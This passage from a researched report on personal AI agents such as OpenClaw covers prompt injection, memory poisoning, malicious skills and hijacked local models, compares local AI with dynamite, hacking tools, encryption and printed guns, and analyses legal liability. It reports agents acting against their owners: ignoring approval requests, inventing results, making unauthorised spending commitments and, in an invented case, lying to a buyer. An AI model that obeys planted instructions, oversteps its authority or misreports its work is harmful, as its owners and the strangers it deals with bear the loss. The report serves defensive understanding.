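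The largest case in this group began with Cline, an AI programming assistant. Its makers used Claude to sort problem reports, which anyone could file. On 28 January, an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then used several other flaws to get malicious code into an official Cline update. The update also installed OpenClaw, with full access to the system, on thousands of computers whose users had never chosen to run such an agent.

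A hidden instruction can also stay in the agent's memory. IMDA describes an attack in two harmless-looking parts. One is an instruction to gather all the relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report. The other is to copy any such collection to an outside backup. The next time the owner asks for a report, the agent sends the data to the attacker.

Laboratory tests suggest that this kind of attack works well. In one test that Zheng and colleagues cite, attacks that planted lasting instructions in the agent's files succeeded 95.5% of the time, even against models that resisted single malicious messages. In another test, attacks on a working OpenClaw installation succeeded 24.6% of the time at first, and 64% to 74% of the time after the researchers tampered with the agent's memory, identity files or skills. The researchers designed these attacks to succeed, so the figures measure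 how weak the defences were, not how often owners suffer such attacks.

### Malicious skills and installers

A skill contains instructions for the agent and may also contain code for it to run. A malicious skill can therefore do harm through its code, like any other harmful download, or through instructions for the agent to do the harm. The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February, though some of the increase may be due to more thorough searching. ClawHub had about 13,700 skills in March. The 824 malicious skills would be about 6% of that total, and a larger share if ClawHub had fewer skills in February.

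Some of these skills posed as YouTube downloaders, cryptocurrency trackers or tools for Google's office software, and installed a program that steals data from Macs. In late June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that more had appeared, two of which also stole data from Macs. Other skills may waste the owner's money. In one experiment, a malicious skill made an agent process up to nine times as many tokens as normal, and owners who use a hosted model pay for each token.

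Scanners don't reliably identify bad skills. Zheng and colleagues cite a study that used three scanners on 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% by all three. One scanner looks for known harmful programs and another for suspicious instructions, so they catch different things. Some of the disagreement must also come from false alarms, so nobody has a firm count of malicious skills.

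A fake installer gives the owner a tampered copy of the program they wanted. People downloaded the ARTEX copy, which had a hidden backdoor, about 9,000 times. Genuine software can carry malicious code too. Early in 2026, an attacker stole the publishing password for Axios, a widely used programming library, and released a version that gave outsiders remote control of Windows, Mac and Linux computers. That version reached some OpenClaw installations. Downloading only from official sites wouldn't have protected the affected OpenClaw owners, or the people who installed the Cline update.

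### Attackers who borrow someone else's model

Owners can also expose the model itself. People who run a model at home often use a program such as Ollama, which answers requests from other software on the same computer. If the owner lets it accept requests from the internet and doesn't set a password, strangers can use the model too. Sysdig, a security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama installations in more than 130 countries.

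*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, October 2026) describes an attack that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent the decoy complete instructions for a hacking agent, which was to find new targets, break into them, steal passwords and databases, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Some of the instructions were meant to overcome the model's refusals, for instance by describing the theft of access keys as ordinary programming work.

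The owner of a hijacked model pays for the electricity or, if the exposed service passes requests to a hosted model, for the tokens. The attacker stays anonymous and doesn't risk a ban. If the model runs locally, the attacker also gets the privacy of local use without buying a graphics card. Some of the unobserved local use that worries researchers may therefore take place on the computers of people who don't know about it.

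Attackers find exposed models quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that appeared in a public search engine within three hours and received more than 113,000 requests in a month. About 26,000 of these (23%) were attempts to find or exploit AI models. Symantec's decoy logged over 127,000 requests, mostly from people checking what was there or trying stolen keys. Serious attempts seem much rarer. Between March and May, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoys to run hacking or reverse-engineering tools.

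These companies sell security products, and decoys record attempted attacks, not successful ones. Many exposed home models are probably too small to carry out a long break-in. But an attacker who can choose among thousands of them loses little if most fail.

### Why non-experts are more exposed

OpenClaw's default settings favour convenience. The agent can open any file its owner can, including those that hold the agent's own passwords, unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which confines it to a closed-off part of the computer. It may also take orders from anyone in a shared Slack channel. IMDA also warns that OpenClaw by default keeps its activity log in a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart, so an owner who discovers a problem may have no record of how it began. An expert can change all these settings, but a beginner may not know they exist.

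Broad permissions also make the agent useful. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), says the fundamental tension in such systems is that more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous. He doubts that most average users will fully understand the security problems.

Inexperienced owners also don't know what normal behaviour looks like. A hijacked agent uses the same passwords and permissions as before, so its activity may look ordinary even to security software. A network engineer might wonder why the agent was contacting an unfamiliar server at night, but someone who paid an installer 500 yuan to set it up would probably never check its connections.

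These are good reasons to expect more trouble among beginners, but they aren't measurements of it. Yue's expertise didn't protect her inbox, and experts may connect their agents to more valuable systems.

### A local model is not a cure

A local model can keep the owner's messages and files away from a model provider, but the agent still has the same tools, reads the same web pages and can install the same skills. A hidden instruction can make the agent send private files to an attacker whether the model is local or hosted, and small models are easier to trick. With a local model, no model company can notice that the agent has started behaving strangely and cut it off.

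Running a model locally can also create new weaknesses. NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw intended to be more secure. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes a mistake in NemoClaw's network settings that let malicious websites reach the owner's Ollama server. A visit to such a website was enough to let it change the template (the standard text that the server wraps around each conversation) and so plant lasting instructions in the agent.

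### What owners can do, and whether it works

Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide for people without technical training. The table lists their main recommendations, with a weakness of each.

| Protection | What it helps prevent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent on a separate machine or a limited user account | Damage to the owner's files | MJ Rathbun ran on a separate virtual machine and still harmed someone else |
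| Require approval for risky actions | Accidents and hijacking | The agent may ignore a request typed into the chat, as Yue's did |
| Use only the official skill catalogue, and scan each skill | Malicious skills | The catalogue has held hundreds of them, and scanners disagree |
| Back up files before large jobs | Permanent loss | A backup can't recall a message the agent has sent |
| Never paste passwords or keys into the chat | Leaks | The agent may be able to read them elsewhere |
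| Use prepaid credit for hosted models | Runaway bills | This sets no limit on a hijacked local model |
| Install security fixes at once, but wait three to five days for other updates | Known flaws and faulty updates | The owner has to tell the two apart |

Requiring the owner's approval works better if the software enforces it. The model has to interpret an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" it. A program that blocks every deletion until the owner clicks a button works even if the model ignores its instructions. IMDA also advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, which rules out much of what a personal assistant is for. Dania Durnas of Aikido Security, whom Shambaugh quotes, argues that making OpenClaw fully safe amounts to rebuilding ChatGPT with more work.

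Researchers have tested agents' default protections more thoroughly than the safety advice given to owners. Zheng and colleagues cite a test of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's built-in protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks. They also offer a skill that applies many of their recommended settings automatically, but they leave it to future studies to find out whether owners adopt the measures and whether the measures work in practice. A simple trial could give half of a group of new owners the safer settings, then send everyone's agent a harmless test email containing a hidden instruction. The researchers could count how many agents followed the instruction and how many owners switched the protections off within a month because they were inconvenient.

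### What has changed since early 2026

OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, fixes some of the worst defaults. Its setup program blocks any network installation that would leave the agent accessible without a login, according to Help Net Security. This should prevent many new cases of the kind O'Reilly found, even among owners who never read a security guide. TechSpot reports that the new version also keeps passwords out of the chat history and the text given to the model, shows where a plugin came from before installation, and can restrict the agent to one working folder. If a scheduled task changes, the owner's earlier approval of it expires.

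OpenClaw also has a built-in security check and stricter settings that owners can copy, but owners have to know about them. The test that found a 17% success rate predates version 2.0, so it doesn't measure how much the new defaults help.

Sharing an agent is still risky. OpenClaw's security guidance is written for cases where everyone who can instruct an agent trusts one another. Version 2.0 lets several people use one agent with different levels of access, but its developers say these controls are not a security boundary. This version also keeps an unencrypted copy of part of the conversation in the browser, where other people may be able to read it on a shared family computer.

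An owner who accepts the default settings during setup in late 2026 is much less likely to leave the control page open to strangers. But sandboxing is still off by default, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction in an email can run commands outside a sandbox.

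## Comparison with explosives, hacking tools, encryption and printed guns

Capable models have run on home computers for only a few years, so there is little history to judge them by. Dynamite, the Kalashnikov rifle, published hacking tools, strong encryption and home-made guns have much longer records, and each gave ordinary people an ability that governments or specialists had mostly kept to themselves. All of them spread despite attempts to control them, but some attempts worked much better than others.

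### Dynamite

In *Power to the People* (2019), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed technologies from open ones. Governments and a small scientific elite control closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, while anyone can buy an open technology, tinker with it and find uses its inventor never planned. One of her two main historical cases is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 and sold for mining and construction. Armies found it too unstable for artillery, but it was ideal for small groups of revolutionaries because it was much more powerful than gunpowder and much safer to carry than pure nitroglycerine.

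Dynamite was also easy to get. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) gives a price of 36 cents a pound in Oregon and describes people buying explosives at local hardware shops or by post. Nobel tried to control production through patents and his own factories, but rivals copied the product. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book, puts the number of varieties at up to 125. Governments were slow to regulate them because railways and mines depended on explosives.

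The Russian group People's Will used dynamite to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and anarchists carried out hundreds of bombings around the world over the following decades. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reports Cronin's finding that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests easy access affected where people attacked. But manufacturers also built factories near mines, railways and cities, where labour disputes were common, so access may not explain the whole pattern.

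Hammes writes that regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The United States didn't regulate in the same way, and bombings continued there until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. Anarchists and unionists carried out 216 American bombings between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. That figure must leave out many bombings, since The New York Times reported one a month in Chicago alone in 1908. Europe and America also differed in policing and politics, so the comparison is only moderate evidence that regulation worked.

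People who worry about wide access can point out that small groups across the world armed themselves with dynamite, a useful commercial product, and that governments acted late because too many businesses wanted it. Sceptics can reply that bombings in America stopped when the motive weakened, even though explosives were still available. The comparison with AI fails on supply, because every bomb uses up some dynamite and the bomber has to buy or steal more, which lets a government regulate the factory and the shop. A model can be downloaded once and used for any number of attempts.

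### The Kalashnikov

Cronin's other main case, the AK-47, began as a closed technology. Soviet leaders kept the rifle secret and didn't export it even to their North Korean allies during the Korean War. After Stalin's death, Nikita Khrushchev used it to win allies and earn money. China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon making it, and Yugoslavia worked out how to copy it, according to Law and colleagues.

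The Kalashnikov was light, simple and reliable, so an insurgent with little training could match a government soldier at close range. Rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. Cronin treats the rifle as one cause among several. Colonial empires were also collapsing, and both superpowers were funding insurgencies, so the rifle's share of the increase is unknown. In her reply to the reviewers, she writes that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year, citing a 2006 newspaper article.

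The Soviet government stopped keeping the rifle's design secret because it saw an advantage in sharing it. Open-weight models also spread because their developers choose to publish them, and a government that wants influence abroad could encourage this for similar reasons. Unlike copies of a model, rifles need a factory and a supply of ammunition. They also have few harmless uses, so the public loses much less from restrictions on rifles than it would from restrictions on language models.

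Cronin uses the two cases to list the features that attract violent groups to a technology. It should be accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, effective, and useful for many purposes. It also helps if it works well in combination with other technologies and has symbolic power. A local model has most of these features, but it probably lacks the symbolic power of the Kalashnikov, which appears on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, objects that almost all the same features make a technology good for harmless purposes. The list is therefore a poor guide to what governments should restrict, though it may help predict which technologies terrorists will adopt.

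### Metasploit and the debate over hacking tools

Security testers have argued since the early 2000s about whether to publish software that breaks into computers. In 2003, most public exploits (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw) needed expert changes before they worked reliably on a real target. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) describes how this led the tester HD Moore to build Metasploit, a free toolkit of exploits that others could use without rewriting them.

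The first version of Metasploit came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits, and most of those who noticed it thought it was a terrible idea or badly made. Version 2.0 followed in April 2004 with 19 exploits, and experienced exploit writers dismissed it as a tool for script kiddies. It still grew quickly, and version 2 reached about 50,000 users, according to *Metasploit 3.2 BSD Licensing* (2008), published by the security company Rapid7, which bought the project in 2009. Governments left the toolkit in circulation and prosecuted people for breaking into computers without permission.

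Metasploit gave beginners attacks they couldn't have written. In 2011, the security researcher Josh Corman proposed "HD Moore's Law", which holds that the power of a casual attacker grows as fast as Metasploit does. Securosis, a security research firm, says volunteers sometimes turned a newly published exploit into a Metasploit module within hours.

Data on flaws give a rough idea of how much published exploits matter. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* found exploit code for 23% of published flaws and signs of real attacks on 2%. Attacks were seven times as likely on a flaw that had exploit code. If *x* is the chance of an attack on a flaw without published code, then

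0.77*x* + 0.23 × 7*x* = 0.02, so *x* = 0.0084.

The chance that a flaw is attacked is therefore about 0.8% without published exploit code and 5.9% with it. That is a sevenfold difference, although researchers saw no attacks on most of the flaws that had exploit code. Some of the difference must come from selection, because people prefer to write exploits for flaws that attackers would want anyway.

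Supporters of publishing exploit code early argue that it pushes companies to repair flaws faster and helps them detect attacks sooner. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* tested this on flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and found support for neither claim. When exploit code came out before the fix, attacks began 98 days earlier on average, and companies took about 10 days longer to repair the flaw. This is evidence against publishing before a fix exists, but it is much less relevant to a toolkit of attacks on flaws that companies could already have repaired.

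The benefits of publishing hacking tools are harder to measure. Litvak (2020), in *Advanced Pasta Threat*, mapped which attackers had adopted open-source hacking tools and found that adoption was growing. But when asked about the ethics of publishing in The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, Litvak said there were still no hard data on the benefits. Testers use these tools to find weak points and train new staff, but nobody has counted the break-ins this prevented. People who disagree about publishing the tools are therefore in much the same position as those who disagree about open-weight models.

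A crackdown on pirated copies of the hacking tool Cobalt Strike does seem to have worked. Companies use this commercial program to test their defences by imitating an attacker, and criminals have used pirated copies for years. Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, the program's owner, began the joint crackdown in 2023. Two years later, the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80%, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the partners also seized more than 200 web domains. These are the company's own figures, and some criminals may have hidden their copies better or switched to a different tool.

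The crackdown was possible because Cobalt Strike controls hacked computers through a server, which investigators can find and shut down. A locally run model needs no such server. An agent that attacks other computers sends traffic across the internet, but that traffic doesn't necessarily reveal which model the agent uses.

### Mirai

Mirai is a clearer case of what happens when someone publishes a working attack tool. The program searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers, and tried to log in with passwords from a list of 62 factory-set combinations. It then used infected devices to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) traces its start to 1 August 2016. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in the first 20 hours and controlled 200,000 to 300,000 in September.

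On 30 September, Mirai's author posted the code on a hacking forum. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 separate control networks and recorded 15,194 attacks, though they couldn't prove that a different person ran each network. On 21 October, one of these networks, not the original, attacked the internet company Dyn and cut off many popular websites. Another group added an attack on home routers, and the number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000 in late November.

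SecurityWeek reports that the network company Level 3 found that the number of infected devices more than doubled, to nearly 500,000, after the code's release. The original network was already large and active, so some growth might have happened anyway. But the new versions and most of the new control networks would have been much harder to create without the code.

Nobody could withdraw Mirai from circulation, but defenders still reduced the damage. The number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers, and infections on Telefónica's Colombian network fell by 98.5%, which suggests that the operator also took action. Mirai offers evidence both for restricting open-weight models, since copies appeared within weeks, and for preparing for their spread, since the repairs worked against every copy that relied on the same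 weakness.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Armies, diplomats and spies were long the main users of strong encryption, and American export law classed it as a munition. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

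The controls were harder on companies. For much of the 1990s, American firms generally needed special permission to export encryption software unless it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find one in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key, which Americans could already use within the United States, has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, so searching them all at the same speed would have taken more than 10²³ years.

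The restrictions applied to electronic copies but not to printed books. In 1997, PGP's publishers exported its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. That May, a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was speech under the First Amendment, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government removed most of the restrictions in January 2000.

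The weak export versions were still causing trouble in 2015, when researchers discovered that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using them. Roughly a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable at first. Strong encryption, meanwhile, had made online banking, shopping and private messaging much safer. Criminals used it too, and the police complained of losing evidence. But the FBI overstated the problem when it claimed that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017. It later admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and the Washington Post put the true figure at between 1,000 and 2,000.

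Encryption controls are the best historical argument against restricting open-weight models. They failed to stop encryption from spreading, drove business to foreign competitors and made ordinary users less safe. However, encryption mainly protects information. Criminals can hide behind it, or use it to lock a victim's files and demand a ransom, but an encryption program can't choose a victim or find a way into a network. The mathematics was also already public, so a competent programmer could write a new version of PGP. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, so control before release is more practical than it was for encryption, although control after release is about equally hard.

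### Printed and home-assembled guns

In May 2013, the Texas group Defense Distributed published the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department demanded the files' removal under the same export rules that had once covered encryption, but copies were already on file-sharing sites. The dispute over publication lasted for years. Since 2020, export rules have in effect required a licence to post ready-to-print files for a working gun openly on the internet, though unlicensed copies are still easy to find.

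Better designs followed, including the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that appeared in 2020. People can build it without buying any part that European law controls, and rebels in Myanmar have used it. Building one still takes a printer, metalwork, ammunition and patience. In 2019, a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with home-made guns, some of which had printed parts. He couldn't get through the door, and his guns jammed repeatedly, but he killed two people nearby.

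In the United States, kits of nearly finished parts have mattered more than 3D printers. The resulting "ghost guns" have no serial number, so police can't trace them to a buyer. Police sent 1,629 suspected ghost guns to the federal firearms agency, the ATF, for tracing in 2017, more than 19,000 in 2021 and 27,490 in 2023. Some of the increase may be due to police getting better at recognising and reporting them, and they were still a small share of all the guns the agency traced. Printed guns are rarer but increasing. Police in about 20 cities recovered just over 30 in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024, according to data collected by the campaign group Everytown.

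A 2022 federal rule made sellers of many gun kits add serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds, as they would for a finished gun. The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The Court noted that someone who had never seen one popular kit before turned it into a working gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The ruling concerned kits and unfinished parts, so it didn't settle which gun design files people may publish.

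Ghost-gun traces rose about twelvefold in the four years to 2021, and by roughly 40% in the next two years. The rule probably contributed to the slowdown, but several states had also passed laws and cities were suing manufacturers. The evidence still fits the pattern seen with dynamite, where governments had more success controlling physical products than information. For AI, this supports screening orders for custom DNA and dangerous chemicals. There is no equivalent measure for fraud or hacking, because the attacker has nothing to buy except a computer.

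### The same features side by side

The table compares the technologies as an ordinary user would meet them. "Hacking tools" covers Metasploit and Mirai.

| | Dynamite | Kalashnikov | Hacking tools | Strong encryption | Home-made guns | Local AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Full price | Full price | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing for a file; full price for a gun | Almost nothing for the weights |
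| Physical materials | Explosive and detonator | Rifle and ammunition | Any computer | Any computer or phone | Printer or kit, metal parts, ammunition | Computer with enough memory, plus whatever the task needs |
| Skill required | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little for a kit, more for printing | Little for a digital task an agent can finish; much more in a laboratory |
| Traceability | Good where sellers keep records | Poor once smuggled | Moderate, through servers and traffic | Hides the message, often not the sender | Poor | Poor for the model; varies for the attack |
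| Possibility of recall | Police can seize stocks | Slow and partial | None, but repairs blunt old attacks | None | None for files; police can seize guns | None |
| Value to defenders | Low | High for armies | High | Very high | Low | High |
| Harmless uses | Many, mostly industrial | Few | Security testing and teaching | Very many | Sport and collecting | Very many |

Local AI spreads most like hacking tools and encryption, and its range of harmless uses is closest to that of encryption. For physical attacks, it is more like a file for printing a gun, because the attacker still needs materials. Any single comparison is therefore likely to be wrong about some kind of misuse. Comparing local AI only with dynamite makes its use in hacking look too easy to control, while comparing it only with encryption makes its use in biological weapons look too hard to control.

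### A tool that adapts

All the older technologies do a fixed job. Each of Metasploit's early exploits targeted a flaw in particular software, and it failed against companies that had patched that flaw. Mirai could infect only devices whose passwords were on its list, until a programmer added an attack on routers. A capable model can do some of that programmer's work. GLM-5.3, for example, turned published Firefox patches into working exploits. The supply of exploits therefore depends less than it used to on what experts decide to publish.

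IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* extends the old argument about publishing hacking tools to AI, because the tools and explanations that researchers publish for one another can also become training data. Withholding a new exploit might now keep it from future models as well as from today's attackers, but the models that defenders use would also lack it.

A model can also help a beginner by reading an error message and suggesting what to try next, which the guides that come with gun files and hacking tools can't do. AI has so far helped novices much more with digital work than with laboratory work, so the difference between a model and a fixed tool is greatest for tasks the model can do itself.

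Language models are more flexible than conventional hacking tools but less reliable. A tested exploit does the same thing each time on the same target, while a model may produce made-up results or bad advice, as when agents reported cryptocurrency thefts that had never happened. A skilled attacker can check for such mistakes, but a novice may still do better with an old, dependable tool when one exists for the job.

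The ability to adapt also helps defenders. Metasploit can show a company that an attack works, but someone still has to write the fix. A model can find the flaw, demonstrate it and propose a fix. AI could therefore be more valuable to defenders than earlier hacking tools were, provided they can check and install the fixes in time. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, which studied 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited, found that defenders took about a month after a fix came out to repair half of the vulnerable machines, while attackers took about two and a half months to reach half of their peak activity. If AI speeds up attackers more than defenders, the record of older tools will understate the risk from published models.

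## How responsibility should be divided among makers, distributors and users

An AI agent can cheat a stranger without anyone choosing that, so it is harder to know whom to blame first than when someone fires a printed gun, which is usually deliberate. The agent may also use software from half a dozen people who have never met. Jin and colleagues call this a "many hands" problem, because one bad action by OpenClaw may depend on a vague instruction, the model's plan, a faulty plugin and a loose permission setting. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes a related "responsibility gap", in which an agent's maker couldn't foresee the harm and its user couldn't control it, so neither seems to be at fault.

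Any division of responsibility has to be fair to the people held responsible and should also give someone a reason to prevent future misuse, but these aims often conflict.

### One fraud, seven parties

In an invented case, a retired bus driver pays an installer $70 to set up an agent to sell a camper van. Because customers complain when agents refuse requests, the installer downloads a copy of an open-weight model that a stranger has modified to remove its refusals. The installer adds a free skill for selling second-hand goods and leaves the approval prompts off, which is the default. The agent falsely tells a buyer that the van has a new engine, and the buyer pays $8,000 too much.

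| Party | What they did | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Published the weights | Tested how easily users could remove the refusals, or held the weights back |
| Modifier | Removed the refusals and shared the copy | Kept the copy private |
| Hosting site | Distributed the model and the skill | Checked uploads and acted on complaints |
| Framework author | Let the model send messages unsupervised | Made approval the default for offers and payments |
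| Skill author | Wrote the selling instructions | Told the agent to state only facts the owner had confirmed |
| Installer | Chose the parts and the settings | Turned approval on and explained the risks |
| Owner | Asked for the sale and received the money | Read the messages before they went out |

In this careless version, the owner tells the agent only to "get a good price". In a deliberate version, the owner tells the agent to lie about the engine. In a hijacked version, a hidden instruction in the skill sends the buyer's $8,000 to the skill's author.

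### The owner's choice

The simplest argument for blaming the owner is that a tool does nothing until someone decides to use it. Lawyers use the term "intervening act" for a decision that comes between someone's earlier conduct and the harm. A free and deliberate one can relieve those who acted earlier of responsibility. An owner who tells an agent to lie is as guilty as one who types the lie, and it would be unfair to hold every maker of a useful product responsible for what its worst customers do.

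This argument is much weaker in the careless version, because the owner never chose to lie. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that the law holds dog owners responsible because they should know that a dog can bite and how to prevent it. A retired driver may not know that an agent can invent an engine. Still, the owner has the buyer's $8,000, and it would be fair to make them return it even if they did nothing wrong.

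Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, compares the owner of an AI agent to someone who hires an independent contractor. The customer sets the goal and the contractor chooses the means, so the customer generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongdoing. Yao applies this comparison to a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao thinks such a general request shouldn't authorise so large a commitment. If the agent had no spending limit or approval step, the company that built or supplied it may be liable, though an owner who knowingly gave it that authority would share the blame.

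The comparison is incomplete because a cheated buyer can sue a human contractor but not an agent. Yao puts the agent's developer or supplier in the contractor's place, but in the van case several unconnected people shared that role. The installer is the best candidate among them because he or she took money for the work, chose a model that wouldn't refuse, left approval off, and knew that the customer couldn't judge the result. The owner relied on a paid installer, as most people do with a gas boiler.

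### What the developer could foresee

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected something of the kind. The developer couldn't have predicted this sale, but could have predicted that people would remove the model's refusals, because thousands of modified models were already online. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, so their effects are hard to track. The developer therefore has no good chance to prevent harm after publication, which is a strong reason to be careful beforehand.

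If foreseeing harm were enough to create liability, almost everyone would be liable, including car dealers, who can foresee that some customers will drive badly. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under strict liability, which requires payment regardless of fault, the developer would owe the money. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would accept this result and that the rule would push developers to make models refuse useful requests.

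Ramakrishnan also considers it indefensible for developers never to be liable for misuse, and prefers a negligence rule, which holds people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. A court can then weigh the danger of a release against its benefits. Supporters of strict liability object that nobody would be negligent if no known precaution could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

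By this standard, the buyer has a weak case against the developer. A lie about an engine looks like any other sales message, so stronger refusals might not have prevented it even if nobody had removed them. A developer would be much more to blame for publishing an untested model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus.

But the developer might be unable to pay for a disaster on that scale. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below add the cost of each programme to the expected loss.

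| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society as a whole, but the developer, which can't lose more than $5 billion, saves money by choosing the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives developers more reason to take precautions, because a careful developer may owe nothing. This is true if a court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, since the developer would then pay $50 million instead of the $60 million it would otherwise face. But if the court required the comprehensive programme,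 the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

So neither rule would make this developer spend $200 million on safety. Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability isn't enough and wants regulation before release, partly because fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating dangers and disclosing what they find.

### The cheapest precaution

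Another approach assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose one installation in 1,000 causes an $8,000 fraud each year. The expected annual loss is $8 per installation, so a precaution is worthwhile only if it costs less than the amount it cuts from that loss. The figures below are invented and include the owner's time.

| Precaution | Yearly cost per installation | Loss prevented |
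|---|---|---|
| Owner reads every message before it goes out | $200 | $7.20 |
| Installer turns on approval for offers and payments | $5 | $5.60 |
| Framework author turns on that approval for everyone | $1.20 | $4.80 |
| Hosting site scans skills | $0.50 | $0.80 |

Reading every message prevents the most fraud but costs far more than it saves. The framework author can do the most good for the money, because turning approval on by default would reach every new installation. An installer who then turned it off would be much more clearly at fault.

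Choi (2025) makes a similar argument in *Tainted Source Code* about sites that host open-source software, comparing them to food banks and blood banks, which accept donations from many people and can check them all in one place. A hosting site could verify uploaders' identities, scan files and remove harmful ones. It can also act long after a developer has lost control of the weights. In the hijacked van case, it would be harsh to blame the site for the skill's first victim, but it would not be harsh to blame it for the tenth if it had ignored nine reports. Removal is only a partial remedy because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

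Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, combines these arguments in *Responsibility follows control*. He would make developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Many American states already divide responsibility for drunk driving this way. A bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for a later crash, but the driver is still responsible too.

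Buytaert's principle identifies who could have acted, but not how much each of them should pay. Giving up control should also count as a decision under the principle. Otherwise, a developer could avoid responsibility by publishing the weights and pointing out that it no longer controlled them.

### Gun makers as the test case

A 2005 US law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, shields gun makers and sellers from lawsuits over the criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. The Congressional Research Service's *Limiting Tort Liability of Gun Manufacturers and Gun Sellers* counts six exceptions. *Dispelling the Myths* (2021), by the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, argues that these leave room for legitimate claims, including those over defective guns and negligent entrustment (supplying a gun to an irresponsible person).

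Mexico sued seven gun manufacturers and a distributor over guns that reached drug cartels. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against it in June 2025. According to Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Court held that merchants become accomplices only if they knowingly take steps to promote a crime, not merely by knowing that some customers will commit one. This makes sense as a test for accomplices, but a company can be careless without being an accomplice.

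An AI law similar to the gun law would protect the model developer in the deliberate van case, where the owner is plainly the main culprit. It would probably also protect the framework author in the hijacked case, because a criminal's misuse causes the loss, unless the buyer could prove a defect. Yet the framework author's precautions matter most in that case. The protection might not apply at all in the careless case, because nobody set out to commit a crime. The gun law offers little guidance on an agent that lies without instructions, because a gun doesn't choose its target.

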